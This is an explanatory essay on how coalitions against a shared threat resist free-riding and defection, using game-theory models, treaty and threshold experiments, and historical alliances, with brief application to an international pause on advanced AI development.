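# How coalitions against a shared threat hold together despite incentives to defect, and what this means for restraining AI

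## What these coalitions are and how they come apart

A coalition is a group of separate parties that act together for a common goal while keeping their own interests and the power to leave. The members may be states, cities, firms or traders, and they are often rivals. Athens and Sparta, which competed for the leadership of Greece, joined forces in 481 BC against a Persian invasion. Spain and Venice, competitors for the Mediterranean, fought the Ottoman Empire together in the Holy League of 1571. In the 1930s the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. All three cases appear in *The Coalition* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, and it takes such wartime partnerships as a model.

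In each case every member wanted the danger dealt with, but most would have preferred that others bear the burden. Coalitions against a shared threat break up far more often because members try to leave the burden to others than because they disagree about whether to deal with the threat.

### Coalitions, alliances and voluntary associations

Writers on war use "coalition" more narrowly. In *Wartime Alliances versus Coalition Warfare*, the political scientist Weitsman (2010) defines a coalition as an ad hoc arrangement for one mission, which dissolves when the mission ends. An alliance usually forms in peacetime, and its members expect it to outlive any particular war. She does not claim that the line between them is sharp, and the United States has fought its recent wars in coalitions made up largely of its own allies.

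Scholars differ on whether an alliance needs a document. Weitsman allows informal alliances, while Poast and Dancy (2026) hold that the written form is central to a formal one. They add that the wording is often vague enough to let a state decide for itself what to do when a crisis comes. From here on, "coalition" has a wide sense that includes alliances, which are coalitions with a standing promise. Neither word implies that the members work closely together. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were partners in the Second World War even though, as Military Strategy Magazine points out, Soviet forces fought no meaningful battles beside American and British troops.

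A voluntary association is broader than both. It is any body whose members are free to join and leave, such as a golf club or a treaty organisation. No authority above the members can make them stay or contribute. A national government can make its citizens pay taxes for an army, but nobody can compel states in this way, because international law binds a state only with its consent. In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* (Issues in Science and Technology), the economist William Nordhaus calls this the Westphalian dilemma, after the 1648 peace that recognised a system of sovereign states. A legislature can, however, turn a voluntary pact among firms in its country into law.

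A threat is shared when each member expects to suffer if nobody contains it, and no member is both able and willing to contain it alone. The members need not be equally threatened. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Saudi Arabia had reason to fear for its own territory, Egypt was taking in Kuwaiti refugees, and Western governments worried about oil. Weitsman counts almost 50 countries that contributed to the war in some way, and they plainly did not all fear the same thing.

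The source of the danger also matters. The Greek coalition faced an outside enemy, Persia, while countries that agree to cut emissions are trying to protect themselves from the combined effect of their own emissions. A coalition of this second kind has to watch its own members and whoever stayed out, rather than a foreign army.

### Contributing and holding back

Some coalitions ask their members to contribute resources such as troops, ships or money. Others, called restraint coalitions, ask their members to refrain from something profitable, as arms limits, embargoes and emission caps do. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the same distinction between "resource contribution" cases, such as volunteering for military service, and "constraint" cases, such as limiting pollution.

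The Gulf War is a simple example of the contributing kind. Foreign governments pledged about $54 billion, including about $10 billion from Japan, to offset American costs that Weitsman puts at $61 billion. If Japan had paid nothing, it would have saved that money and annoyed Washington, but it would not have gained the power to threaten the other members.

If eleven countries promise to disarm and one keeps its weapons, that country saves the cost of disarming and can dominate the other ten. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such a party a foul-dealer. According to *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case is special because the cheat ends up better off than if everyone had kept the agreement, and its partners end up worse off than if there had never been one. If the cheat aims for a decisive lead before the others can respond, the defection is a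 breakout.

Some restraint coalitions carry less of this danger than others. A country that ignores its emission cap keeps its cheap energy and may undersell its neighbours, but this does not enable it to conquer them. A trader who breaks an embargo gains the customers the others turned away, which is a real but limited advantage. Coalitions that depend on contributions carry some of the danger too, because a wartime partner can hold back its own army to prepare for disputes after victory. Still, the two kinds differ enough that success in raising troops and money is weak evidence that the same parties could keep an arms limit.

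Military alliances mix the two. A dataset of alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2018, hosted by the Swedish QoG Institute, records promises of active military support as well as promises of neutrality and non-aggression, which only commit a state to refrain from fighting. Most proposals to restrain AI belong with the restraint coalitions. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most of the plans they reviewed would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) both propose stopping development past such a limit.

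### Five ways to fail

A coalition can fail because of parties that never join, and in four further ways because of those that do.

- **Staying out.** The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty under which rich countries capped their emissions for 2008 to 2012, attracted no new participants from middle-income and developing countries.
- **Paying too little.** For decades several of America's allies in Europe and Asia have left much of the cost of their defence to the United States.
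- **Secret cheating.** The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and went on developing the weapons in secret.
- **A separate deal.** In 1573 Venice made its own peace with the Ottomans, and the Holy League was finished.
- **Open exit.** The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol and withdrew its support in 2001.

The last four are forms of defection, meaning any breach of what a member owes the coalition. Staying out is not defection, because an outsider owes the coalition nothing, but it can do as much harm. The outsider may also be free-riding, which means enjoying the coalition's protection without contributing a fair share.

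Whether a member contributes too little depends on what share it agreed to. The political scientist Scott Wolford, in *American Alliances and the Long Peace*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, describes the uneven burden in America's alliances as partly a bargain. The United States carried more of the cost and gained influence over its allies' foreign policies. Germany and Japan also had little need to rearm to their pre-war levels, which made it easier for their former enemies to trust them. If he is right, Washington knowingly accepted some of what looks like free-riding.

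### Public goods and club goods

Free-riding is tempting because these coalitions produce public goods. One person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and nobody can stop people who haven't paid from using it. National defence is the textbook case, because an army that protects a city also protects the residents who dodged their taxes. One person's use of a club good also leaves no less for others, but people who haven't paid can be kept out. A film in a half-empty cinema is no worse for one more viewer, but the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket.

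*Public Goods*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the incentive to defect with a good that costs 150 to produce and is worth 100 to each of two people. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If only one pays, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both gain nothing. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so the good is never produced, even though both want it.

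This is not inevitable. When few parties are involved and the good matters a great deal, contributing can be the selfish choice. The Stanford entry on free-riding has the example of a place with no police, where joining the neighbourhood vigilantes may be worth a resident's while. David Hume made a related point in 1739: two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, since each sees that the project collapses without him, but a thousand neighbours will each look for an excuse. (Nordhaus has a modern version for climate treaties, in which stable coalitions stay small or promise little.)

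The same good can also be public in one setting and a club good in another. Radio was a public good until digital technology made it possible to lock out listeners who had not paid. Defence is a public good inside a country, but an alliance can decline to defend a state that has not joined, so Nordhaus counts NATO as a club, with obligations on defence spending as the dues. The main benefit of a restraint coalition is the absence of a danger, which outsiders enjoy as much as members do. Its builders therefore usually have to add a benefit they can withhold, such as trade on good terms.

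### Two games

Suppose two countries, A and B, each promise to limit a weapon. The table gives each country's payoff for every outcome, with A's first.

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the promise, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. A therefore does better by breaking it in either case. B faces the same numbers, so both break the promise and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first studied at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in 1950. In a single round, only the order of the four numbers matters, not their size. The table also shows the harm a foul-dealer does, since the country that keeps its word alone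 gets 0, less than the 1 it would have had with no agreement.

Trust doesn't help here, because if A is completely sure that B will comply, A is also sure that it can get the 5 by defecting.

The game changes if the lone defector gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because it faces a penalty or would suffer from the weapon along with everyone else. If B keeps the promise, A now prefers to keep it too (3 against 2). If B breaks it, A still prefers to break it (1 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It is stable for both parties to keep the promise or for both to break it, and which outcome they reach depends on what each expects of the other. If A thinks B will keep the promise with probability *p*, keeping it is worth 3*p* to A and breaking it is worth 2*p*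 + (1 − *p*), so A should keep it when *p* is above one half. Other payoffs can raise that threshold. In the encyclopedia's version, a shared stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, so a hunter should be more than three-quarters sure of the partner before going after the stag.

In an assurance game, good evidence that a partner is complying can be enough to keep a member cooperating, but in a prisoner's dilemma that evidence makes no difference unless a breach leads to a penalty or a lost reward. Real coalitions play more than one round, so a member can respond to this year's breach next year if it notices in time.

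A coalition may also contain both kinds of member, and then one strongly tempted member is enough to make the other defect too. Suppose A faces the original numbers, B faces the milder ones, and each knows this. A will defect. B would have complied with a partner it could trust, but it knows A will defect, so it defects too, and both end up with 1.

### What "holding together" can mean

People who say a coalition held or failed may be judging any of four things. Participation is how many of the parties that matter joined and stayed. Compliance is whether they did what they promised. Duration is how long the arrangement lasted, and containment is whether the threat stayed in check.

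The Gulf War coalition did well on three of these but not on duration, because it was never meant to last. Thirty-eight countries, including the United States, supplied nearly 800,000 troops. Foreign governments delivered $53.75 billion of the $53.95 billion they pledged to the United States, according to figures that Weitsman reproduces, though South Korea had paid only $251 million of its $355 million. Once Iraq left Kuwait, the coalition had no further reason to exist.

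NATO, by contrast, has lasted much longer than the average alliance, which Wolford estimates survives about eleven years. It has outlived the Soviet Union by more than thirty years, and for most of that time there have been complaints about who pays. Wolford credits the American alliances with part of the long peace among the great powers since 1953. This is plausible but hard to prove, because we can't observe whether wars would have happened without the alliances.

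Kyoto failed first on participation. As designed, the protocol would have covered 63% of the world's 1990 emissions, but by 2012 it covered barely a fifth of emissions. "There were no penalties for dropping out," Nordhaus said in *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014), an article from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria. Perfect compliance by the remaining members would not have rescued the protocol either. Analyses that Nordhaus cites found that even extending its cuts permanently would have had a limited effect on the climate.

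High compliance deserves some suspicion because members can easily keep a promise that requires little more than they would have done anyway. A treaty like that can have wide participation, high compliance and a long life while the threat grows. Containing the threat is the coalition's purpose, but containment is the slowest of the four measures to show. Anyone judging a coalition therefore usually has to rely on participation, compliance and duration, and consider how much the members gave up.

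### The order of the work

Anyone building such a coalition, or judging whether one will last, should take the steps in order because the later steps depend on answers from the earlier ones. For example, inspectors need to know what a member would gain by cheating to know what to look for.

1. Measure what each member would gain by defecting, and so which of the two games it is in.
2. Judge the threat: whether the members fear it enough, and will go on fearing it, for the fear to do some of the work.
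3. Choose the members. Some parties can wreck the effort by staying out, while others add little except another vote.
4. Divide the costs, if necessary with side payments, meaning money, technology or access that makes joining worth a reluctant member's while.
5. Arrange verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether members are keeping their commitments.
6. Arrange enforcement, so that penalties or lost benefits make compliance pay, and settle who will bear the cost of punishing.
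7. Prepare for separate deals and exits, including what the remaining members will do on the day after one of them leaves.

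## Measuring the incentive to defect

Whether a member keeps to an agreement depends on what it gets by staying and what it would get by leaving or cheating. The payoff table for two countries compares these amounts in the simplest case, where each country chooses once. Real coalitions usually have more members, some face a danger that strikes at a definite point, and most last long enough for members to react to one another. Economists have a simple model for each of these situations. The numbers in these models are only illustrations, because nobody can measure a government's payoffs precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough to tell a slight temptation from an overwhelming one.

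### How many members will stay

The standard test comes from research on cartels, which are groups of firms that hold back output to raise the price. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry in which some firms form a cartel and set the price, and the rest sell as much as they like at that price. In this model, the outsiders always earn more than the members, because they get the high price without cutting their output. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same problem with mergers in 1950, when he wrote that the promoter of a merger could expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from other firms.

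A cartel can hold together because a member that leaves and expands its output lowers the price for itself as well as for everyone else. Whether a member gains by leaving therefore depends on how its current earnings compare with what it would earn outside the smaller cartel left behind. A cartel is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining, and stable if both conditions hold.

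d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has a stable cartel. Start with a "cartel" of one firm, which has no reason to leave. If no outsider wants to join it, the search is over. If one does, then a cartel of two is internally stable, because a firm that gains by joining would lose by leaving again. Keep adding firms in this way until nobody outside wants to join or nobody is left outside.

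The stable cartel can be very small, however. In one worked example, exactly three firms join, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred. With ten firms, the example implies that the three members earn about 2% more than they would under open competition, while the seven outsiders earn about 5% more. A cartel of all ten would raise every firm's profits by a third.

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) takes a similar approach to treaties and concludes that they can achieve little when many countries share the resource. A simplified example shows why.

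Suppose each of *N* parties can choose whether to restrain itself. A party that does so loses *c*, and every party, including itself, gains *b*. Assume that *b* is less than *c*, so nobody would restrain itself alone, and that *c* is less than *Nb*, so everyone is better off if all restrain themselves than if none do. If *k* parties form a coalition and restrain themselves, each member gets *kb* − *c* and each outsider gets *kb*. The members decide together whether to go ahead, and doing so leaves them no worse off only if *kb* is at least *c*. The minimum number of members is therefore *c*/*b*, rounded up to a whole number.

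This minimum is also the stable size. Take *N* = 10, *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.5, so *c*/*b* is 3.5 and the minimum is four. With four members, each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one leaves, the other three would each get −0.5 by continuing, so they stop and the leaver gets nothing. Each member therefore does better by staying. With five members, each gets 1.5, but a member that leaves gets 4 because the remaining four continue, so it leaves. The same happens at every larger size, and the gain from leaving is always *c* − *b*, or 2.5. An outsider gets 4 when the coalition has four members and would get 1.5 by joining, so it stays out.

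A coalition of four is therefore the only stable one whose members restrain themselves. A coalition of two or fewer is trivially stable, because it does nothing and would still do nothing with one more member. The four members get 2 between them and the six outsiders get 24, for a total of 26. If all ten had joined, the total would have been 65.

All ten members could agree to stop cooperating if anyone leaves, but the threat would not be credible. A member who left would lose the whole 6.5 it gets from full cooperation if the others did stop. However, the other nine would still get 5.5 each by continuing and nothing by stopping, so they would have no reason to carry out the threat, and the leaver knows this. The coalition of four is different because the three remaining members would do better to stop.

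The next table varies the cost of restraint and keeps everything else the same.

| Cost of restraint (*c*) | Stable size | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total gain | Total if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | none outside | 5 | 5 |

Everyone joins only in the last row, where there is almost nothing to gain. More elaborate models often give the same result. Barrett (2013) writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that the usual assumptions about costs and benefits support a treaty of three countries, which cuts emissions only slightly. He mentions two other versions that can support full cooperation among more countries, but only where it would hardly differ from no cooperation.

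A small penalty on outsiders can hold the full coalition of ten together. A member gets 6.5 by staying and 9 by leaving, so any penalty above 2.5 is enough to keep it in. If the penalty works, no one incurs it, and the total gain rises from 26 to 65.

A penalty for staying out works only if the members can inflict it, and two or three parties may be too weak to do so. Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that such sanctions make joining resemble an assurance game. Whoever is building the coalition then has to reach a critical mass of members, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did with the help of trade restrictions.

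### When disaster strikes at a threshold

So far we have assumed that each party's restraint is worth the same however many others restrain themselves. That doesn't hold for dangers with a threshold. A fish stock may recover from heavy fishing as long as it stays above a critical size, but collapse if it falls below it. A busy orbit may become unusable once it holds too much debris.

Suppose everyone knows where the threshold for disaster is, and the parties together are doing just enough to stay on the safe side of it. Each party is then pivotal, meaning that its defection would cause a disaster that would harm it too. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The prospect of disaster deters defection, so nobody has to punish defectors.

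*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment with ten groups of six students. Each student started with €40 and in each of ten rounds put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost everything with a probability of 90%. A student who gave €2 every round in a successful group would keep €20, while a student in a group where nobody gave anything could expect €4. Only five of the ten groups reached the target.

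The players did poorly even though the right choice looks clear. Barrett attributes this to their inability to talk to each other, whereas governments can negotiate a treaty. Under the treaty he works out for the six players, each would pay €20. If one dropped out, the other five would do best to cut their payments to €84 in total, just enough that the leaver would pay the missing €36 rather than risk the disaster. Nobody would want to leave, because the leaver would end up with €4 instead of €20.

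Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, then ran an experiment that allowed players limited communication. They put 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions of the game. Before playing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding.

Players contributed by buying poker chips. Each could buy up to ten at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. A €0.10 chip therefore returned €0.50 to the group but only €0.05 to its buyer, which created a prisoner's dilemma. In the basic version, a disaster also cost each player €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips.

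An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who bought none while the others bought theirs would save the €6 but lose €0.75 in returns and €15 in the disaster. The player would have gained by defecting only if the disaster had cost less than €5.25 each. The group as a whole, however, would have wanted to prevent any disaster that cost more than €2.50 each. If the disaster had cost between €2.50 and €5.25 each, it would have been worth preventing, but fear of it would not have been enough to stop free-riding and hold the coalition together.

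With the threshold fixed at 150, eight of the ten groups avoided the disaster. In another version with the same threshold, a spinning wheel set the loss at anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups succeeded. The players evidently did not need to know how bad the disaster would be, as long as they knew the threshold. In each of the two groups that failed, one player had given far less than he or she had pledged. The weakness of making every member pivotal is that one who is careless, spiteful or mistaken can ruin the coalition.

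The result was very different when the wheel set the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Each chip above 100 lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. It cost the buyer €1 and was worth only €0.20 to them (€0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05), but it was worth €2 to the group as a whole. This restored the prisoner's dilemma, and none of the 20 groups that played with an uncertain threshold avoided disaster. Sixteen were certain to fail before the wheel turned. The other four had reduced the risk to between 80% and 93%, but they failed too.

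The pledges may be the most useful part of the experiment for judging real negotiations. Players who did not know the threshold proposed higher group targets than players who did, averaging about 167 chips compared with 150. But their groups then contributed fewer than 80 chips, compared with more than 150 in the other groups. Many said afterwards that they had made their proposals and pledges to get others to contribute.

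Cooperation should break down when the threshold is so uncertain that another chip costs its buyer more than it returns. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of *W* chips, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*W*. With a loss of €15, the buyer gains €15/*W* plus €0.05, which covers the chip's €1 price only if *W* is no more than 15/0.95, or about 15.8. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this dividing line with 500 students, again in groups of ten.

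| Where the threshold lay (chips) | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicted, but the evidence is a little weaker than it looks. The results for the fixed threshold and the widest range match those of 2012 exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and don't independently confirm the earlier findings. At a width of 10, where cooperation should have held, only four of the ten groups made themselves completely safe, though each of the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping. With ten groups in each condition, the difference between eight successes and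 four could also be due to chance.

The players were students who played once for a few euros, so the results may not apply to governments. Their task was also easier in one way, because they knew the exact odds, while real thresholds are usually much less certain. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that puts the critical point for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Better science might narrow such a range, but they warn that early signs of a tipping point may come too late to act on.

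*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* sums up the experiments and reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups with no threshold, but still not enough. A coalition facing an uncertain threshold therefore needs something besides the danger to keep its members in line, such as the penalty on outsiders.

### When cheating takes time to discover

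In the models above, each party decides once, openly, whether to take part. But a member can also stay in the coalition and cheat secretly, and measuring that incentive requires a model with more than one round.

In the earlier example of two countries that promised to limit a weapon, a country's monthly payoff is *T* if it cheats while its partner complies, *R* if both comply, and *P* if neither does. These were 5, 3 and 1 in the original table. If the partner discovers the cheating after *d* months and then gives up its own restraint for good, the cheater gets *T* for *d* months and *P* every month after that. It would have gotten *R* every month by complying.

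The comparison depends on how much the country cares about the future. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a payoff next month counts for 90% of the same payoff today, and a payoff in two months counts for 81%. The factor can also stand for the chance that the agreement lasts another month, since a country gives less weight to future rewards from a treaty that may soon end.

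With these weights, complying forever is worth *R*/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth *T*(1 − δᵈ)/(1 − δ) for the months before discovery, plus δᵈ*P*/(1 − δ) for the months after it. Multiply everything by (1 − δ), and complying is at least as good as cheating if

*R* ≥ *T*(1 − δᵈ) + δᵈ*P*

which rearranges to

δᵈ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The numerator is what the cheater gains each month before discovery, and the denominator is how far its payoff drops once the partner responds. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.9 a month, then 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, so the threat deters cheating if the partner discovers it within six months, but not if discovery takes seven. In present value, complying is worth 30, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it lasts six months and 30.9 if it lasts seven.

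The partner's permitted delay depends heavily on the inputs. It rises to 13 months if the country is more patient, with a monthly factor of 0.95. It falls to two months if the gain from cheating is 9 a month instead of 5. An inspection system that is fast enough for one weapon or government may therefore be too slow for another.

This assumes that the partner never forgives, which is doubtful, because punishment hurts both sides. Once the cheating is discovered, each country gets 1 a month when it could have 3, so both would gain by cooperating again. If the cheater expects this, the threat deters much less. Suppose the partner discovers the breach after one month and punishes it for only one month. The cheater gains 2 now and loses 2 next month, which counts for only 1.8 today, so cheating is worthwhile even though discovery is almost immediate. It would take 21 months of punishment to cancel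 the gain from six months of undetected cheating.

Barrett built this difficulty into the repeated version of his 1994 treaty model, in which an agreement has to survive its members' temptation to forgive a defector instead of punishing it. His conclusion was as pessimistic as for the one-off version. The problem gets worse as membership grows, because nine countries that drop their restraint to punish a tenth also punish one another. Barrett expects such threats to work better in regional agreements, which have few members and where neighbours deal with each other often.

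A breakout is more serious, because meeting the condition deters cheating only if the partners can still punish the cheater afterwards. Suppose four months of secret work gives the cheater a decisive lead, after which it can take 5 a month whatever its partners do. A detection delay of six months still satisfies the inequality, but it doesn't deter the cheater, because by then its partners can no longer reduce its payoff to 1 a month.

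Patience doesn't help here either. Suppose a breakout succeeds with probability *q*, in which case the cheater gets 5 a month forever. Otherwise its partners stop it at once and it gets 1 a month forever. Complying gives 3 a month forever. The breakout is worth trying if 5*q* + (1 − *q*) is more than 3, or equivalently if *q* is above one half. The discount factor drops out because patience raises the value of lasting victory and lasting peace in the same proportion. Each member also knows that the others can make the same calculation, which gives a nervous member a reason to break out first.

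When a breakout by one member could be decisive, the key measure is the response window, which is the time the other members have to detect the breakout and act before it succeeds. If the breakout takes four months, partners who need three months to detect it and two more to agree on a response will be a month too late. The same problem applies to a pause in AI development if a short secret effort could produce a decisive lead.

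### Different members and longer memories

These models assume that all members are alike, but in practice some parties suffer more from the danger and some have more to give up. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) studied a treaty model with two types of country, one more sensitive to pollution than the other, and found that the difference did not enlarge the stable coalition. Where a stable coalition existed at all, it was very small. This result comes from one model without side payments, though, and a coalition builder who can pay reluctant members has more options.

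Countries can also change their minds about whether to join. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021), membership can change over time and members cooperate only in part. The coalition in this model can be large, and it can grow. Asking less of members at the start may thus bring in more of them, though each would contribute less.

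One objection to the ten-party example is that it assumes a member considering leaving expects all the others to stay. A member with more foresight would consider who might follow it out. Kamijo and Nakanishi revised the cartel model so that firms look ahead in this way and the cartel can adjust its prices to influence outsiders. They found that relatively large cartels can last.

The treaty example shows how this could happen. Suppose members leave one at a time, cannot come back, and foresee every later exit. In a coalition of seven, each member gets 3.5. A member that leaves expects others to follow until only four remain, when it will get 4 as an outsider, so it leaves. In a coalition of eight, each member gets 4.5. Leaving would again set off exits until four remained, giving the first to leave only 4, so every member stays. Eight is now a stable size, with a total gain of 52 instead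 of 26. Nine and ten are still too many, because a member that leaves expects the exits to stop at eight.

So farsighted members can do much better than the simple model predicts, though they still fall short of the full 65. This depends on members believing that one exit would quickly lead to others. A member that leaves the coalition of eight gets 7 for as long as the other seven carry on, well above the 4.5 it got inside. If the others took a year to react, a member could still gain by leaving.

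## Judging whether the threat alone will hold members together

Fear of disaster kept most of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups cooperating when the players knew the exact threshold for disaster. Governments facing an enemy have no known threshold, so each estimates the danger from its own position and revises that estimate as events unfold. A coalition may need only a few inspectors and mild penalties if every member is badly frightened and stays that way, but past coalitions suggest that such lasting fear is hard to count on.

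### What makes a state threatening

According to balance-of-threat theory, which the political scientist Stephen Walt developed in the 1980s, states ally against the state that threatens them most, even if it isn't the strongest. Walt (1997), in *Why Alliances Endure or Collapse*, writes that the threat a state poses depends on its power, proximity, capacity to attack and how aggressive others believe it to be. During the Cold War, most rich countries sided with the United States even though it was the stronger superpower. On this theory, they did so because the Soviet Union was closer to most of them, kept large armies ready to advance and seemed more hostile.

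An alliance should therefore weaken when its enemy becomes weaker or seems less aggressive. It can also weaken while the enemy is as dangerous as ever, if a member comes to see a partner as the greater danger or finds another way to protect itself. Some evidence supports the last possibility. Conklin (2022), in *Defense Spending and Alliance Reliability*, found that alliances tend to end early when members raise their peacetime military spending, though less so when they expect a war. It is uncertain which causes which, since a government that already doubts its allies has good reason to arm.

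A growing threat can also divide a coalition. Spain and Prussia joined the coalition of 1793 against revolutionary France but left after the French victories of 1794 and 1795. France was more dangerous by then, but they no longer believed they could beat it. Walt points out that a clever aggressor encourages such thinking by exaggerating its strength and claiming its aims are limited.

### The common-enemy effect

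Psychologists and sociologists have studied the same question in smaller groups. At a boys' summer camp in 1949, Muzafer Sherif set two groups against each other and then had them play together against a visiting team, which made them friendlier for a time. He thought this a poor remedy because it only shifted the hostility to a conflict between larger groups. Arthur Stein reviewed the research in *Conflict and Cohesion* (1976) and concluded that an outside conflict unites a group only under certain conditions. The danger must threaten all the members, and they must already have some cohesion and believe that acting together will help, which Spain and Prussia no longer believed by 1795.

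Niou and Zeigler (2019) observe in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* that enemies often form alliances. They cite Zeigler's earlier finding that about 75% of rebel alliances in civil wars were between groups that had fought each other or held opposing ideologies. Wars involving such alliances were more likely to recur. A common enemy can apparently bring rivals together without resolving their disputes.

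Promises made during the struggle may not help much. Niou and Zeigler describe a laboratory experiment by Ke, Konrad and Morath in which players won a prize as allies, then either shared it or fought each other for all of it. Some players could declare beforehand that they would not attack their partners, but these nonbinding declarations did not make fighting less likely.

### The Greek cities after Persia

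Athens and Aegina ended a war with each other to join the Greek coalition against Persia in 481 BC. But many Greek cities stayed neutral or submitted, and only 31 appear on the victory monument at Delphi.

The danger was unequal even among the members. Athens lay in the path of the invasion, while Sparta and its neighbours in the Peloponnese could fortify the narrow isthmus that led to them. In 479 BC, when the Persians were about to occupy Athens for a second time, the Spartans kept Athenian envoys waiting for days while the wall across the isthmus was nearly finished. Herodotus writes that they sent their army only after a man from Tegea, an allied city, pointed out that no wall would protect them if the Athenian fleet joined the Persians.

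The Greeks won that year, and Sparta soon lost interest in the war. The Greek cities in the Aegean and on the coast of Asia Minor still feared Persia, but they disliked the Spartan commander, Pausanias, and asked Athens to lead them instead. Sparta sent a replacement, but the cities refused to follow him, and Sparta then left the war to Athens. According to Thucydides, Sparta wanted to be rid of the Persian war, worried that service abroad would corrupt its officers, and thought Athens friendly and capable enough to take over.

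The new coalition, which historians call the Delian League, started in 478 or 477 BC as a voluntary defence pact. Members supplied ships or money. Around 470 BC the island of Naxos tried to leave, and Athens besieged it and forced it back in. A few years later the Athenians destroyed a large Persian force at the Eurymedon river, in what is now southern Turkey, which further reduced the danger from Persia. In 465 BC Thasos revolted over a quarrel with Athens about trading posts and a mine, which had nothing to do with Persia. After a siege that lasted into a third year, Athens made the Thasians pull down their walls, surrender their fleet and give up the mine.

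Thucydides partly blames the allies for their inability to resist Athens. Most had preferred to pay money instead of serving, so they had financed the Athenian navy and had few forces of their own. The Delian League lasted more than seventy years, until Athens lost the Peloponnesian War in 404 BC, but Athenian force held it together for much of that time. Its long life is therefore weak evidence that fear of Persia kept its members together.

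### China in January 1941

The truce between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists came under strain much sooner, while Japan still occupied much of the country. The two sides had stopped fighting after December 1936, when Chiang Kai-shek's own generals detained him at Xi'an and pressed him to resist Japan. When full-scale war began in 1937, the Communist forces came under nominal Nationalist command. The Japanese advance slowed after Wuhan fell in late 1938. The danger was still great, but neither party now expected Japan to destroy it within months.

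Meanwhile the Communists expanded behind Japanese lines, and their armies grew from tens of thousands of soldiers to several hundred thousand by 1940. Chiang is said to have called the Japanese a disease of the skin and the Communists a disease of the heart. The Nationalists ordered the Communist New Fourth Army to move north, and in January 1941 their troops surrounded its headquarters column of about 9,000 in Anhui province and killed or captured most of it. Historians still argue over which side provoked the clash.

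Neither party formally ended the alliance. Both still needed Japan to lose, and an open break would have made that harder. But they had largely stopped cooperating, and full civil war resumed in 1946, the year after Japan surrendered.

Balance-of-threat theory can explain this, because a partner can grow into a threat while the enemy remains one. But that possibility also makes the theory hard to use for prediction. An observer in 1940 could see that both Japan and the Communists threatened Chiang, but would have had to guess which he feared more.

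### The alliance against Hitler

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union did better, staying together until Germany surrendered. The danger had not been enough to unite them at first. Stalin made a pact with Hitler in 1939, divided Poland with him, and became Britain's ally only when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, accepted the alliance, joking that if Hitler invaded hell he would find something favourable to say about the Devil.

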